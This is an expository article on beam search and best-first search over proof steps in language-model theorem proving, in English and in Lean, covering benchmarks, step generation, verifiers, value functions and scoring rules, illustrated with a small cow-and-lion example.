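# Beam search and best-first search over reasoning steps in theorem proving with language models

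## Proofs as sequences of steps, and the language models that write them

Beam search and best-first search are procedures for building a proof with a language model that can suggest several next steps at each point. Both keep a collection of unfinished proofs, score them, and use the model to extend the ones that score well. Beam search keeps a fixed number and extends all of them in each round. Best-first search puts every unfinished proof in a priority queue and always extends the one at the top. Researchers apply these procedures to proofs in ordinary English and to proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language.

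### A small proof, in English and in Lean

Take four statements about two animals:

- The cow is rough.
- The lion visits the cow.
- If something is rough then it visits the lion.
- The lion is nice if the cow visits it and something visits the cow.

Proving that the lion is nice takes two inferences. The cow is rough and rough things visit the lion, so the cow visits the lion. Each animal now visits the other, so by the last rule the lion is nice. The puzzle is adapted from a training example in Creswell and Shanahan's *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022). The original example includes the cow's visit among the given statements, so it needs only one inference.

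Creswell and Shanahan define a reasoning step as a pair ⟨s, i⟩, in which the selection s is a set of statements and the inference i is one statement. A reasoning trace consists of a context C of given statements and a sequence of steps. The trace is connected if every selected statement either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each inference follows logically from its selection. A trace that has not yet reached its goal is a partial proof. A simple program can test whether a trace is connected by looking up where each selected statement came from. Testing validity also requires judging whether each i follows from its s, and searching in English differs from searching in Lean mainly in who or what makes that judgment.

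The two steps of the cow proof can be written in order as a chain, or drawn as a tree that links each conclusion to the statements it depends on. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) define the task in terms of such trees in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*. The root is the goal, which they call the hypothesis, the leaves are the given statements that support it, and every node in between is a conclusion the model has to write itself.

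The Lean version below is nearly the same argument. It leaves out the lion's visit, reduces each sentence to a single proposition, and adds a rule the proof does not need, `h5`, that the lion is also nice if the cow is cold.

```lean
example (rough visits nice cold : Prop)
    (h1 : rough) (h3 : rough → visits)
    (h4 : visits → nice) (h5 : cold → nice) : nice := by
  apply h4
  apply h3
  exact h1
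```

The last three lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that transforms the proof state, meaning the goals still open and the assumptions available for them. In Lean, one step is one tactic applied to one proof state. At the start the only goal is `nice`. The tactic `apply h4` uses the rule that the cow's visit makes the lion nice, and the goal becomes `visits`. Then `apply h3` changes the goal to `rough`, and `exact h1` closes it, since `h1` is the assumption `rough`. Unlike the English proof, which started from the known facts, this one works backwards from the goal.

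### One step at a time

A model can also write a whole proof in one go. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) trained models of both kinds on puzzles like the one above. The all-at-once model takes the statements and the question and outputs the answer with a complete proof. The iterative model applies a single rule each time it runs. The system adds each conclusion to the statements and runs the model again until it outputs "None". The all-at-once model got the proof exactly right for 98.7% of questions that needed one inference and 86.4% of those that needed five, and the iterative model scored almost the same.

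The choice between generating a proof in one shot and step by step mattered more on proofs that people had written. Yang and colleagues trained models of the same size both ways on science questions, and the share of entirely correct proofs rose from 27.1% in one shot to 31.8% step by step, before any search. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches for Lean in *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*. Generating the whole proof is simpler and needs less communication between the model and the checker, but the model isn't given the intermediate proof states and typically struggles with long proofs. Generating one tactic at a time is an easier task, so a fairly small model is enough, and theirs has 7 billion parameters.

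Lean papers call the model that proposes steps the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a proof state s, the policy assigns each tactic t a probability P(t | s). A search can try several tactics at each state instead of only the likeliest, but the possibilities then multiply. Eight candidates at each state make 64 partial proofs after two steps and 32,768 after five. The possibilities also multiply in English proofs. With 25 statements to draw on, a first inference might combine any of 300 pairs, and its conclusion becomes a 26th statement for the next inference to use.

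The result is a tree of possible proofs, whose branches are alternatives, so one successful path is enough. It is easy to confuse with a proof tree, which represents a single proof and whose branches are premises, all needed for the conclusion.

Greedy decoding needs the least compute. It takes the likeliest step each time and never goes back, which can make it miss a proof. In the Lean example, suppose the policy gives `apply h5` a probability of 0.5 and `apply h4` a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks `apply h5`, and Lean accepts it because the rule exists and its conclusion matches the goal. The goal is now `cold`, which no assumption leads to. If the policy would have given 0.9 to each of the two tactics needed after `apply h4`, greedy decoding has missed a proof with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.32.

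The same thing happens with words. A language model's probability for a sequence y given an input x is a product over its positions,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and taking the largest factor first does not make the product largest. *Cascaded Beam Search* (2023), a paper on machine translation, makes this point about greedy choices in general: they are locally optimal and likely to give a worse sequence overall. A translator that starts badly still ends up with a sentence of some kind, though, whereas a prover can end up with nothing.

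In English, the failure is less abrupt. If we add the rule that rough things are cold, a model may write "the cow is cold", which is true but useless. The other statements remain, so the model can still reach the proof, but it has used one of a limited number of steps. Creswell and Shanahan's system returns "Unknown" if it has not finished after a preset number of steps. A false conclusion does more harm, because it is added to the context and later steps can build on it.

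### What certifies a step

Yang and colleagues give an example of a false step by an earlier model, EntailmentWriter. From the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurred, the model concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. Neither premise mentions June. The hypothesis placed the next new moon on June 30, and the model filled in a date that would lead there. The conclusion is fluent and on topic, and no program can reject it the way Lean rejects a bad tactic.

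A search over English proofs therefore uses a score in place of a checker. The score can come from the policy's own probability, from a verifier (a model trained to judge whether a single step is valid), or from a value function (a model trained to judge how promising a partial proof is). The search returns the finished proof with the highest score. Creswell and Shanahan say that they cannot guarantee every step is correct, and that their design only makes errors less likely. They also rely on a fine-tuned model, the "halter", to decide when to stop. After each inference, it judges whether the question can now be answered and, if so, which answer is right. Even when given the correct proof, it chose the right answer for only 88.8% of their science questions.

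Lean runs each tactic the policy suggests. If the tactic fails, Lean returns an error and the search drops the candidate. If it succeeds, Lean returns the new proof state. Once no goals remain, the theorem is proved, however low the path scored. The score only determines what the search tries next, so a bad scorer in Lean wastes time, perhaps a great deal of it, on states like the one with the goal `cold`. When proofs are written in English, a bad scorer can lead the search to return a wrong proof with high confidence.

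Grading differs in the same way. For Lean, researchers count the theorems a system proves within a fixed budget of attempts. For English, they usually compare the output with a reference proof. This is fair for the synthetic puzzles, where Tafjord and colleagues could list every correct proof. It can be harsh when the reference is a human-written proof, and Yang and colleagues warn that their measures don't account for a second valid proof tree for the same question.

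### The test sets

Five collections of problems come up again and again in this work.

- RuleTaker, from Clark, Tafjord and Richardson's *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), consists of synthetic facts and rules in simple English, with statements for the model to mark true or false.
- ProofWriter, the data that Tafjord and colleagues built from RuleTaker for their system of the same name, comes with all possible proofs, more than 3,000 of them for some questions that need five inferences.
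- EntailmentBank, from Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues' *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), has 1,840 grade-school science questions, each with a proof tree by trained annotators, 3.2 steps long on average and 17 at most.
- miniF2F, from *MiniF2F* (2021), contains formal statements of competition and course problems, 488 of them according to *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025), with the International Mathematical Olympiad among the sources.
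- ProofNet, from Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues' *ProofNet* (2023), has 371 undergraduate problems, mostly from textbooks on subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology, each with a Lean statement and a proof in English.

The names RuleTaker and ProofWriter can refer to the same dataset release, made by Tafjord and colleagues. Yang and colleagues call it RuleTaker and use only proofs of depth three or less. Creswell and Shanahan call it ProofWriter, include proofs of up to five steps, and leave out questions that have no proof. The results in these two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

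EntailmentBank has three tasks of increasing difficulty. Task 1 supplies only the sentences that the proof needs. Task 2 adds distractors to bring the total to 25 sentences, and Task 3 requires the model to find its premises in a corpus of about 12,000 sentences. Most results on search concern Task 2, where the model can easily choose a wrong premise.

miniF2F needs a caution of its own. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and the English statement in more than half of the problems, and released a corrected set, miniF2F-v2. Lean certifies a proof of the formal statement. Whether that statement is the problem from the competition is something Lean cannot check.

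### Where beam search comes from, and two ambiguous names

Beam search began in speech recognition with Harpy, a system Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie Mellon and described in *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Harpy followed only a few "best" paths in parallel. Beam search later became the standard way to generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, through its use in machine translation. At each step, it considers every one-token continuation of k partial sentences and keeps the best k.

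A search over reasoning steps extends a partial proof by a whole inference or tactic rather than a single token. A model's vocabulary is finite, so a decoder can score every possible next token in one pass. There are too many possible next steps to list, so the search generates a handful for each partial proof. The model must generate the full text of each candidate, but each one is then a complete claim that a verifier can judge or a complete command that Lean can run.

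The two levels of search are often nested, which is how "beam size" came to have two meanings. Lai and colleagues run token-level beam search on a proof state, and their beam size is the number of candidate tactics generated from that state. In *METGEN* (2022), a system for EntailmentBank, the beam size K is the number of partial proofs kept for the next round. "Beam width" is also ambiguous, since Yang and colleagues use it for the decoding that produces their candidate steps. The clearest usage reserves "beam width" for the number of partial proofs that survive a round and "expansion width" for the number of candidates that one expansion generates.

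"BFS" is more confusing, because it can mean either of the two procedures being compared. It means best-first search in the work of Lai and colleagues and in the name of the Lean system BFS-Prover. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a much-cited framework for searching over reasoning in English, it means breadth-first search that keeps the b most promising states at each step, which the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) rightly likens to a beam search. "BFS with beam size 4" could therefore describe a beam search over four partial proofs or a best-first search that tries four tactics at a time. The quickest way to tell is to check whether the algorithm uses a priority queue, as best-first search does.

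## Producing candidate steps: choosing statements and drawing consequences

A search can only choose among the steps that the policy proposes. To propose a step in an English proof, the policy must choose which statements to combine and work out what follows from them. In Lean, the policy writes a tactic and Lean works out the consequence, so the hard part is picking the right tactic and facts to use with it.

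### Selection-Inference

Creswell and Shanahan use one language model to choose statements and another to draw a consequence from them, and call the pair Selection-Inference. In the cow puzzle, the four statements are numbered 1 to 4. The selection model reads the statements and the question and outputs a line such as "sent 3. We know that sent 1." A program replaces the labels with the sentences, which gives "If something is rough then it visits the lion. We know that the cow is rough." The inference model receives only this text and completes it with "Therefore, the cow visits the lion." This conclusion becomes statement 5 in the context. In the next round, the selection model can pick statements 4, 2 and 5, from which the inference model concludes that the lion is nice.

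The labels keep the trace connected, because a model that refers to statements by number cannot add its own. They do not make the trace valid, since the inference model may write nonsense if the selection model picks two unrelated statements. However, the inference model cannot fit its conclusion to the expected answer, because the question is not in its input.

Each step of a reference proof provides one training example for the selection model and one for the inference model. Given a correct selection, the inference model reproduced the reference conclusion word for word in at least 99.9% of ProofWriter cases. On EntailmentBank, where the same fact can be worded in many ways, 64% of the model's conclusions were similar enough to the reference to count as correct. Some of the other 36% may be good conclusions that are worded differently.

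The halter, which decides when to stop, uses two prompts. The first contains the question and the newest inference, and asks only whether the answer is now known. If the model replies yes, the second prompt omits the question and asks which answer choice most closely matches the inference. If the second prompt included the question, the model could answer a school science question from memory and ignore the proof. ProofWriter has, for every question that asks for a proof of a statement, another that asks for a proof of its negation. It doesn't need this precaution, because the question alone gives the model only a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

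To test whether the answers depended on the proofs, Creswell and Shanahan gave each system the statements from a different question. Selection-Inference still got 9.4% of the EntailmentBank questions right. A model that writes a proof and then an answer got 30.0% right, down from its normal 64.6%, so it must have answered many questions without using its proof.

### Made-up facts

Creswell and Shanahan also counted the questions on which a system used a fact that was not in the context. The table gives the results for EntailmentBank, where only Task 2 has distractors.

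| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes proof and answer freely | 10% | 60% |
| Writes proof freely, halter answers | 15% | 23% |
| Writes proof freely, halter answers, with search | 18% | 40% |
| EntailmentWriter | 3% | 0% |
| Selection-Inference | 1% | 0% |
| Selection-Inference with search | 1% | 0% |

The 1% for Selection-Inference probably comes from formatting failures, where the selection model outputs something other than labels. A simple filter could catch these. On ProofWriter, whose sentences all follow a few templates, no system made up facts on more than 4% of questions.

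Search raised the free-writing model's rate of made-up facts on Task 2 from 23% to 40%, although its answers improved. The value function's training may explain the rise. Creswell and Shanahan made examples of bad steps by replacing a correct premise with another statement from the same context, so the value function never learned that an invented premise is bad. It may well give a high score to a premise invented to fit the question, and a search that optimises this score will then favour that premise. The label system keeps invented premises out of the search.

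The table covers only premises. EntailmentWriter scores 0% on Task 2 because it also cites its premises by label, yet it invented the June date for the new moon. Yang and colleagues labelled 100 of its steps by hand and judged only 43% of them valid.

### Whether the model should have the goal

A model with the goal in its input can write whatever conclusion would lead to that goal, as it did with the date in June. Without the goal, it has no basis for preferring useful consequences, and most true consequences of 25 science facts are irrelevant to the question.

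*Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022) presents SCSearch, a system whose step model receives two statements and writes a conclusion from them without seeing the goal. Three annotators judged 100 steps from each of three systems without knowing which system had produced each step. They accepted 82.3% of SCSearch's steps and 65.0% of those from an end-to-end model that writes the whole proof with the goal in its input.

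Hiding the goal explains only part of that gap. Bostrom and colleagues had also trained their step model on about 120,000 extra inferences derived from Wikipedia, and without them the figure was 74.0%. The difference still matters for whole proofs, because errors accumulate. If a fraction v of steps is valid and errors are equally likely at every depth, a proof with n steps has probability vⁿ of being error-free. For three steps, that is 0.56 at SCSearch's rate and 0.27 at the end-to-end model's. Averaging over the proof lengths in their data, Bostrom and colleagues expect about 58% of SCSearch's proofs to be sound, against about 35% of the end-to-end model's.

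The step model still makes mistakes when the two statements don't belong together. From "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and a statement that "a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", it concluded that earthquakes change the surface rapidly. The two statements don't support that conclusion, but the model had learned to combine whatever it received.

Irrelevant statements were the bigger problem. With distractors present and a limit of 20 steps, SCSearch reached 5.3% of the provable goals when it combined statements in the order they arrived. A model trained to pick promising pairs raised this to 7.9%. Adding the goal to that model's input raised it to 47.4%, and the extra training of the step model raised it to 52.9%. So SCSearch works well only if some part of it has the goal. In the full system, the goal affects which statements the system combines but not what it concludes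 from them, as in Selection-Inference.

A step model that isn't given the goal also can't detect when it has proved it. SCSearch uses a separate model to judge whether a new conclusion entails the goal, and Bostrom and colleagues set it to be strict. On hand-labelled examples, 95.8% of the matches it reported were correct, but it found only 65.7% of the true ones. For example, it did not accept "Sugar is soluble in water" as proof that sugar cubes will dissolve in water. Because it misses matches like this, the 52.9% is an underestimate.

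By contrast, Yang and colleagues' system, NLProofS, gives the goal to the model that writes the steps, so that the steps are relevant, and uses a verifier to catch invalid ones. A filter first discards steps that cite a conclusion the partial proof does not yet contain. In hand-labelled samples of 100 steps, 65% were valid when the model wrote a single chain without the verifier, and 77% were valid with the verifier and search.

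In these results, both approaches beat a model that is given the goal but whose output is not checked. The scores of 77% and 82.3% don't show which approach is better, because the models or the standards of judgment differed too much between the studies. A model that writes the whole proof at once scored 65.0% with Bostrom's annotators and 43% with Yang's.

*Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022) extends SCSearch to questions with a missing premise, where some candidate steps have to start from the goal. It adds a step model that takes a conclusion and one premise and writes another premise that would complete the inference. Given the conclusion "the cow visits the lion" and the premise "the cow is rough", the model might write the rule that rough things visit the lion, but many other rules would also work. The system therefore samples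 up to 40 candidates for a backward step and up to 10 for a forward one.

It then filters them with a round-trip check. For a backward step, the forward model combines the proposed premise with the given one, and the candidate is kept only if the result is close enough to the original conclusion. For a forward step, the backward model must recover each premise from the conclusion and the other premise.

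### Choosing premises in Lean

A policy for a proof assistant normally has the goal, because the proof state includes it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which contains the current state in Isabelle (another proof assistant) and an instruction to suggest the next proof step. The dilemma of the English systems disappears because the proof assistant rejects invalid steps. An invalid jump to the goal only wastes some computing time.

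But choosing statements is harder in Lean than in English. The Lean version of the cow puzzle had four assumptions, while a real theorem can draw on mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) counted 130,262 definitions and theorems in mathlib that a tactic might use. A policy that receives only the proof state has to produce their names from what it learned in training, so it fails when it needs a lemma that was not in its training data.

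ReProver is a prover that looks up premises. Program analysis first removes premises that the theorem cannot use, for instance because the theorem's file does not import them, which cuts the average number of candidates from about 128,000 to 33,000. A retrieval model then picks a small number that suit the current state, and the policy writes a tactic from the state and these premises. ReProver proved 51.2% of the test theorems from mathlib, compared with 47.6% for the same kind of prover without retrieval.

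Retrieval has improved since, but two difficulties remain. *DAPS* (2026) reports that retrieval models favour popular, basic lemmas over the rare one that a proof needs. Its selector, trained on the dependencies between results in mathlib, reaches a recall of 78.74% within the first 16 results, 11.41 points more than a strong earlier selector. A lemma that suits the current state may also not be part of any good proof of the whole theorem. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) tests whether systems retrieve the full set of lemmas that a theorem needs. On 69 research-level theorems, tools that select premises for one tactic at a time recovered 9.3% of the required groups of lemmas within ten results, while a system that drafts a proof sketch, retrieves lemmas for it and then revises the sketch recovered 46.1%.

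### Running a tactic: new state, finished proof or error

A Lean prover expands a proof state by generating several tactics and running each one. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, distinguish three outcomes, all of which can occur in the first state of the cow proof, where the goal is `nice`:

- `apply h4` gives a new state with the goal `visits`, which the search can expand later.
- `exact h4 (h3 h1)` chains both rules in a single tactic and finishes the proof.
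- `exact h1` gives an error, because `h1` proves `rough` and the goal is `nice`.

A tactic can also run for too long, so provers set a time limit.

Running a candidate tactic most often produces an error. Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024) report in *3D-Prover* that ReProver tried almost 500,000 tactics in one pass over the 244 miniF2F validation problems, and about 75% of the tactics failed. Failed tactics can serve as training data. Xin and colleagues pair a tactic that failed with the one that led to a proof from the same state, and train the policy to prefer the second. After this training, their prover solved 70.83% of the miniF2F test problems, up from 70.38%. The improvement appeared at every search budget they tried, but it is much smaller than the variation between runs, which was 3 to 4 percentage points.

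Tactics that succeed can be useless too. Lean accepts swapping the two sides of a sum and then swapping them back, but this only restores the original goal. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rejects a tactic if it produces a goal that occurred earlier on the same path, since any proof found from there could also start from the earlier occurrence. In one representative run, this rule removed 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted.

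Lean has to run a tactic before the resulting state can be scored. *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ways of scoring these states and notes that a better score cannot recover the time already spent running the candidates. Saving that time requires filtering the tactics before Lean runs them.

Lamont and colleagues built one. They trained a model on ReProver's recorded attempts to predict a tactic's effect, its running time and whether it will fail. Their system has the policy generate 64 tactics, keeps 8, 16 or 32 of them, and runs only those. Each tactic i gets a quality score qᵢ and a vector that represents its predicted effect. The chance of keeping a particular pair is proportional to

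$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\,(1 - s^2),$$

where s is the similarity of their two vectors. Two tactics with the same predicted effect have s = 1, so the filter never keeps both, however good they are. The formula extends to larger sets through a determinant.

The prover solved 24.4% of the miniF2F test problems using the 8 tactics the filter chose, and 22.4% using the 8 that the policy rated most likely. With 32 tactics the advantage was smaller, 28.2% against 27.8%, because the filter discarded fewer candidates.

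### Beam decoding or sampling

A policy can produce its list of candidates in two ways. Token-level beam search searches for the k most likely tactics and returns the same list every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, and a higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn.

Beam search is useful when results should be repeatable. Lamont and colleagues used it to generate their 64 tactics so that each filter they compared would start from the same set. But it produces little variety. NLProofS, which writes its steps in English, generates them with beam search, and Yang and colleagues found that the list often contains the same step twice with the premises in a different order. The other steps tend to be similar to one another.

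Sampling produces exact duplicates. In the earlier example, `apply h5` had a probability of 0.5 and `apply h4` a probability of 0.4. Two samples from that policy are identical at least 41% of the time (0.5² + 0.4²), whereas a beam search with two candidates would return both tactics. In a representative run of NanoProof, duplicates reduced the number of different tactics at 32% of the states. To reduce duplicates, Kripner and Straka limit how many candidates may begin with the same token. With a small budget of 16 search iterations per theorem, this added 2.0 points on miniF2F's validation problems.

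Sampling has an advantage over beam search when a prover attempts the same theorem many times. Suppose a proof needs a tactic with a probability of 0.02, and 39 other tactics are more likely. A beam search for 32 candidates will normally miss it on every attempt. A policy that samples two tactics per visit has a 98% chance of producing it at least once in 100 visits to that state, since 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

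Xin and colleagues use both beam decoding and sampling. While collecting training data, they first search using beam decoding with 32 candidates per state. They drop any theorem proved this way as easy, because the proof consists of tactics that the policy already favours. For the remaining theorems, they sample 2, 4 or 8 tactics per state at a temperature of 1.0. In the final test, they sample only two tactics per state, at a temperature of 1.1, and make up to 2,048 attempts per theorem.

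A prover can also get more varied candidate steps by changing the prompt. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), the policy receives a written plan for the proof, with a rough idea and a more detailed version, and each new attempt at a theorem starts with a new plan. Lean cannot check a plan, so the prompt allows the policy to depart from it when the plan does not fit the current state.

### How much the candidates matter

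Yang and colleagues tested whether NLProofS was held back by its candidates or by its scores, using the validation questions of EntailmentBank's Task 2. When they added to the candidates every step of the reference proof whose premises were already available, the share of entirely correct proofs rose by 29.2 points, to 66.3%. When they instead left the candidates alone and had the verifier give every reference step the highest possible score, the share rose by 0.8 points, because a high score cannot help a step that the policy never proposed. Making both changes added 8.9 points to the gain from the first change alone.

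The 29.2 points are probably more than a better policy would achieve, because the improved candidates came from the reference proofs that the test uses for grading. A policy that found different but equally good proofs would get no credit. The gap between 29.2 and 0.8 is still too wide for this bias to reverse the conclusion. Yang and colleagues infer that a policy paired with a verifier needs coverage and variety more than precision, because the verifier can reject bad steps.

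Lamont and colleagues found similar results in Lean with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a prover that writes whole proofs and can add a tree search. The search raised its success rate on miniF2F by 2–4% in relative terms, and a better base model raised it by about 36%.

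## Scoring steps, partial proofs and finished proofs

Once the policy has proposed several steps, the search has to rank them. Most systems score each step and combine the scores into one number for the whole path. A step's score may measure how likely the policy was to write the step, whether the step follows from its premises, whether it leads towards the goal, or how much work remains after it.

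### The policy's own probability

The easiest score to obtain is the probability the policy gave a step when generating it, which requires no second model or extra training. Programs usually store the logarithm of this probability so that they can add scores along a path instead of multiplying them. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69, so scores closer to zero are better.

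The policy was trained on correct proofs, so its probability for a step measures how much that step resembles the steps in those proofs. A high probability is only indirect evidence that the step is valid or useful. In the Lean version of the cow proof, `apply h5` had the highest probability but did not lead to a proof.

Wording affects this score too. Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.45 to "the cow visits the lion" and 0.45 to "the lion gets a visit from the cow". Both sentences express the same inference, which has a total probability of 0.9, but each scores only 0.45.

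Long tactics are also at a disadvantage. A tactic's probability is a product over its tokens, so a tactic of four tokens with 0.9 each scores 0.66, while one of twenty tokens scores 0.12 at the same confidence per token. Some recent priority rules for Lean therefore average over tokens. George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, score each tactic by the average log-probability of its tokens and add up these averages along the path. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* proposes the same rule for its best-first search:

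$$P(a_1,\dots,a_d)=\sum_{t=1}^{d}\frac{g_t}{c_t}.$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_d$ are the tactics on the path, $g_t$ is the summed log-probability of the tokens the model generated for tactic $a_t$, and $c_t$ is the number of those tokens. The short tactic and the long one now both score ln 0.9, so the rule removes the penalty for long tactics. It still penalizes long proofs, because each additional tactic lowers the total.

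Averaging can also hide a bad guess. Suppose nineteen of a tactic's twenty tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, perhaps the start of a lemma's name, has 0.01. The whole tactic has a probability of about 0.008, but the average corresponds to 0.79 per token. Neither paper shows that the benefits of averaging outweigh this drawback. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* reports no experiments, and George and colleagues average over tokens in both of the searches they compare.

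### Verifiers

Yang and colleagues built the verifier for NLProofS by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They shuffle a step's premises, append its conclusion, and train the model to output a score between 0 and 1. The input does not include the proof's goal, so a conclusion cannot score well merely for being close to it.

Valid examples for training come from the reference proofs. Those proofs contain no invalid steps, so Yang and colleagues made some automatically:

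- They removed premises from a valid step, or replaced one with a distractor that a keyword search found among the given statements.
- For EntailmentBank, they also copied one of the premises and used it as the conclusion.
- For RuleTaker, they also negated the conclusion.

A copied premise follows from the premises, so this verifier learned to reject some steps that are valid but useless. Yang and colleagues included such steps because models tend to copy a premise when they cannot produce a real conclusion.

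Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, trained a verifier in two stages to give each step a deductive score. They started from arithmetic word problems, where a program can easily corrupt a step. In one problem, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream. The correct step is that he had 5 × 4 = 20 dollars left after lunch. One kind of false step has a wrong number, such as 10 × 4 = 40. Another is a later step from the same solution, which the context does not yet support. The third comes from an unrelated problem about cookies. Training pushes the correct step's score above the false steps' scores by a set margin.

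These artificial errors are less varied than the errors of a real model. So in the second stage, Zhu and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write ten possible next steps for each context. The verifier from the first stage scored them, and the step with the largest drop in score replaced the wrong-number example in further training. They chose a small model because it makes more mistakes and more varied ones.

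In this procedure, the first verifier's scores determine which of the ten steps is treated as false. If the verifier gives a low score to a valid step with unusual wording, the second stage reinforces that mistake. The ranking objective trains the verifier to score good steps above bad ones, which doesn't ensure that 90% of steps scored 0.9 are valid.

Neither kind of verifier measures whether a valid step is useful. For example, both should give the highest possible score to the conclusion "the cow is cold", which is true but useless.

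### Value functions

Creswell and Shanahan wanted to score steps for usefulness as well as validity. Their value function is a language model that receives the statements, the question and the partial proof. It completes the sentence "The above reasoning steps are" with "correct" or "incorrect", and the score is the log-probability of "correct". A step counts as correct only if it is valid and lies on the shortest reference proof.

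They built the training examples from reference proofs. A three-step proof gives three correct examples, which are its first step, its first two steps and all three steps. They made an incorrect version of each by swapping in a random premise and having the inference model generate a new conclusion. This version counts as incorrect even if the new inference happens to be valid, because the step is no longer part of the reference proof.

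The value function carried over well between datasets. Creswell and Shanahan used one trained on EntailmentBank's science questions to guide proofs on ProofWriter's puzzles, and the system answered 88.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.1% using a value function trained on ProofWriter itself. On puzzles that need five inferences, the gap was a little wider, 61.7% against 63.4%. The model evidently learned something general about whether a conclusion fits its premises.

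It also taught the model to favor repeated steps. ProofWriter's reference proofs often contain the same step more than once, and so do the proofs that the value function rates most highly. The top-rated proof derives "the rabbit needs the rabbit" three times in a row. The repetition doesn't make the logic wrong, but it uses up the limited number of steps.

In Lean, a value function rates proof states, and the main objection is the extra computation. Xin and colleagues point out that it roughly doubles the number of model calls, because each expansion needs one call to propose tactics and another to rate the state. They left it out of BFS-Prover and used only the policy's probabilities.

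### A model's rating of its own steps

A system can also score steps without training a second model. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023), the model that writes the steps also rates them.

 The work concerns word problems and commonsense questions rather than proofs, but the scoring carries over directly. A second prompt, with a few hand-written examples of good and bad steps, asks whether the newest step is correct and offers the answers as multiple-choice options. The score $C_t$ for step t is the probability that the model gives to option A, "correct". Xie and colleagues combine it with the policy's probability $P_t$ for the step:

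$$\mathcal{E}=\prod_{t}P_t^{\lambda}\,C_t^{\,1-\lambda}.$$

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only the policy's probability counts, and at λ = 0 only the rating.

NLProofS also combines the policy's and verifier's scores, but it takes their plain average. The difference matters when the scores disagree. If the policy gives a step 0.95 and the verifier gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5, while the weighted product with λ = 0.5 is 0.22. A single low score therefore lowers a step's combined score more with the product than with the average.

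A model that writes a false step because it misapplies a rule may well misapply the rule again when it rates the step. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate verifier for this reason, citing evidence that language models often fail to find errors in reasoning. Self-rating is still a sensible first choice when there are no reference proofs to train on, since it needs only a prompt.

### Predicting how many steps remain

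George and colleagues score a Lean proof state by estimating its distance from the end of the proof. To get training data, they ran ReProver with best-first search on theorems from mathlib and from Lean Workbook Plus, a collection of formalised problems. For each theorem ReProver proved, they kept the shortest proof found and labelled each state in it with the number of tactics remaining.

Most of these proofs were short, and the average was 2.5 steps, so the researchers kept only 1% of the data from proofs of one to five steps and all of the data from proofs longer than twenty. This raised the average to 10.1 steps. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the number of remaining steps from the proof state.

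The model predicted the exact number of steps for 62.5% of test states when given only the state, and for 75.8% when also given the tactics applied so far. With the tactics included, the mean error was 3.15 steps. Since about three quarters of those predictions were exact, the wrong ones must have missed by about 13 steps on average.

For the search, George and colleagues combine the prediction with the path's log-probability P(s):

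$$C(s)=w\,N(s)+(1-w)\,P(s),\qquad N(s)=-\frac{2\hat n}{N_{\max}}.$$

Here $\hat n$ is the predicted number of remaining steps, $N_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and $w$ is the weight of the prediction. With two minutes per theorem, the search proved 41.4% of mathlib's test theorems using log-probability alone ($w = 0$), 45.2% with $w = 0.2$, 44.5% with $w = 0.5$, and 18.5% using the prediction alone. Repeated runs varied by about 0.7 percentage points.

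A weight of 0.2 may help without doing damage because it limits the prediction's effect. N(s) ranges from −2 to 0, so it can change the combined score by at most 0.4. This is equivalent to changing the log-probability by 0.5, or the probability by a factor of about 1.65. The prediction can therefore reorder paths that have similar probabilities under the policy, but it can't make up for a very low probability.

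The collapse at w = 1 probably comes from the training data, which contains only states that lead to a finished proof. The state with the goal `cold` would never appear in it, because the proof can't be finished from there. The model still has to predict a number of steps for such a state, and it could well predict a small one, since a one-word goal looks easy. The policy's probability gives some protection against dead ends, because the policy is less likely to write tactics that lead to strange states.

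### Combining step scores into a proof score

The simplest way to score a path is to multiply the probabilities of its steps, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Every step lowers the product, so it favours short proofs. Xin and colleagues correct for this in BFS-Prover by dividing the sum by a power of the path's length L:

$$\text{score}(s_L)=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\log p(a_t\mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

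The score is the plain sum of the log-probabilities at α = 0 and the average log-probability per step at α = 1, where the length of the path no longer affects it.

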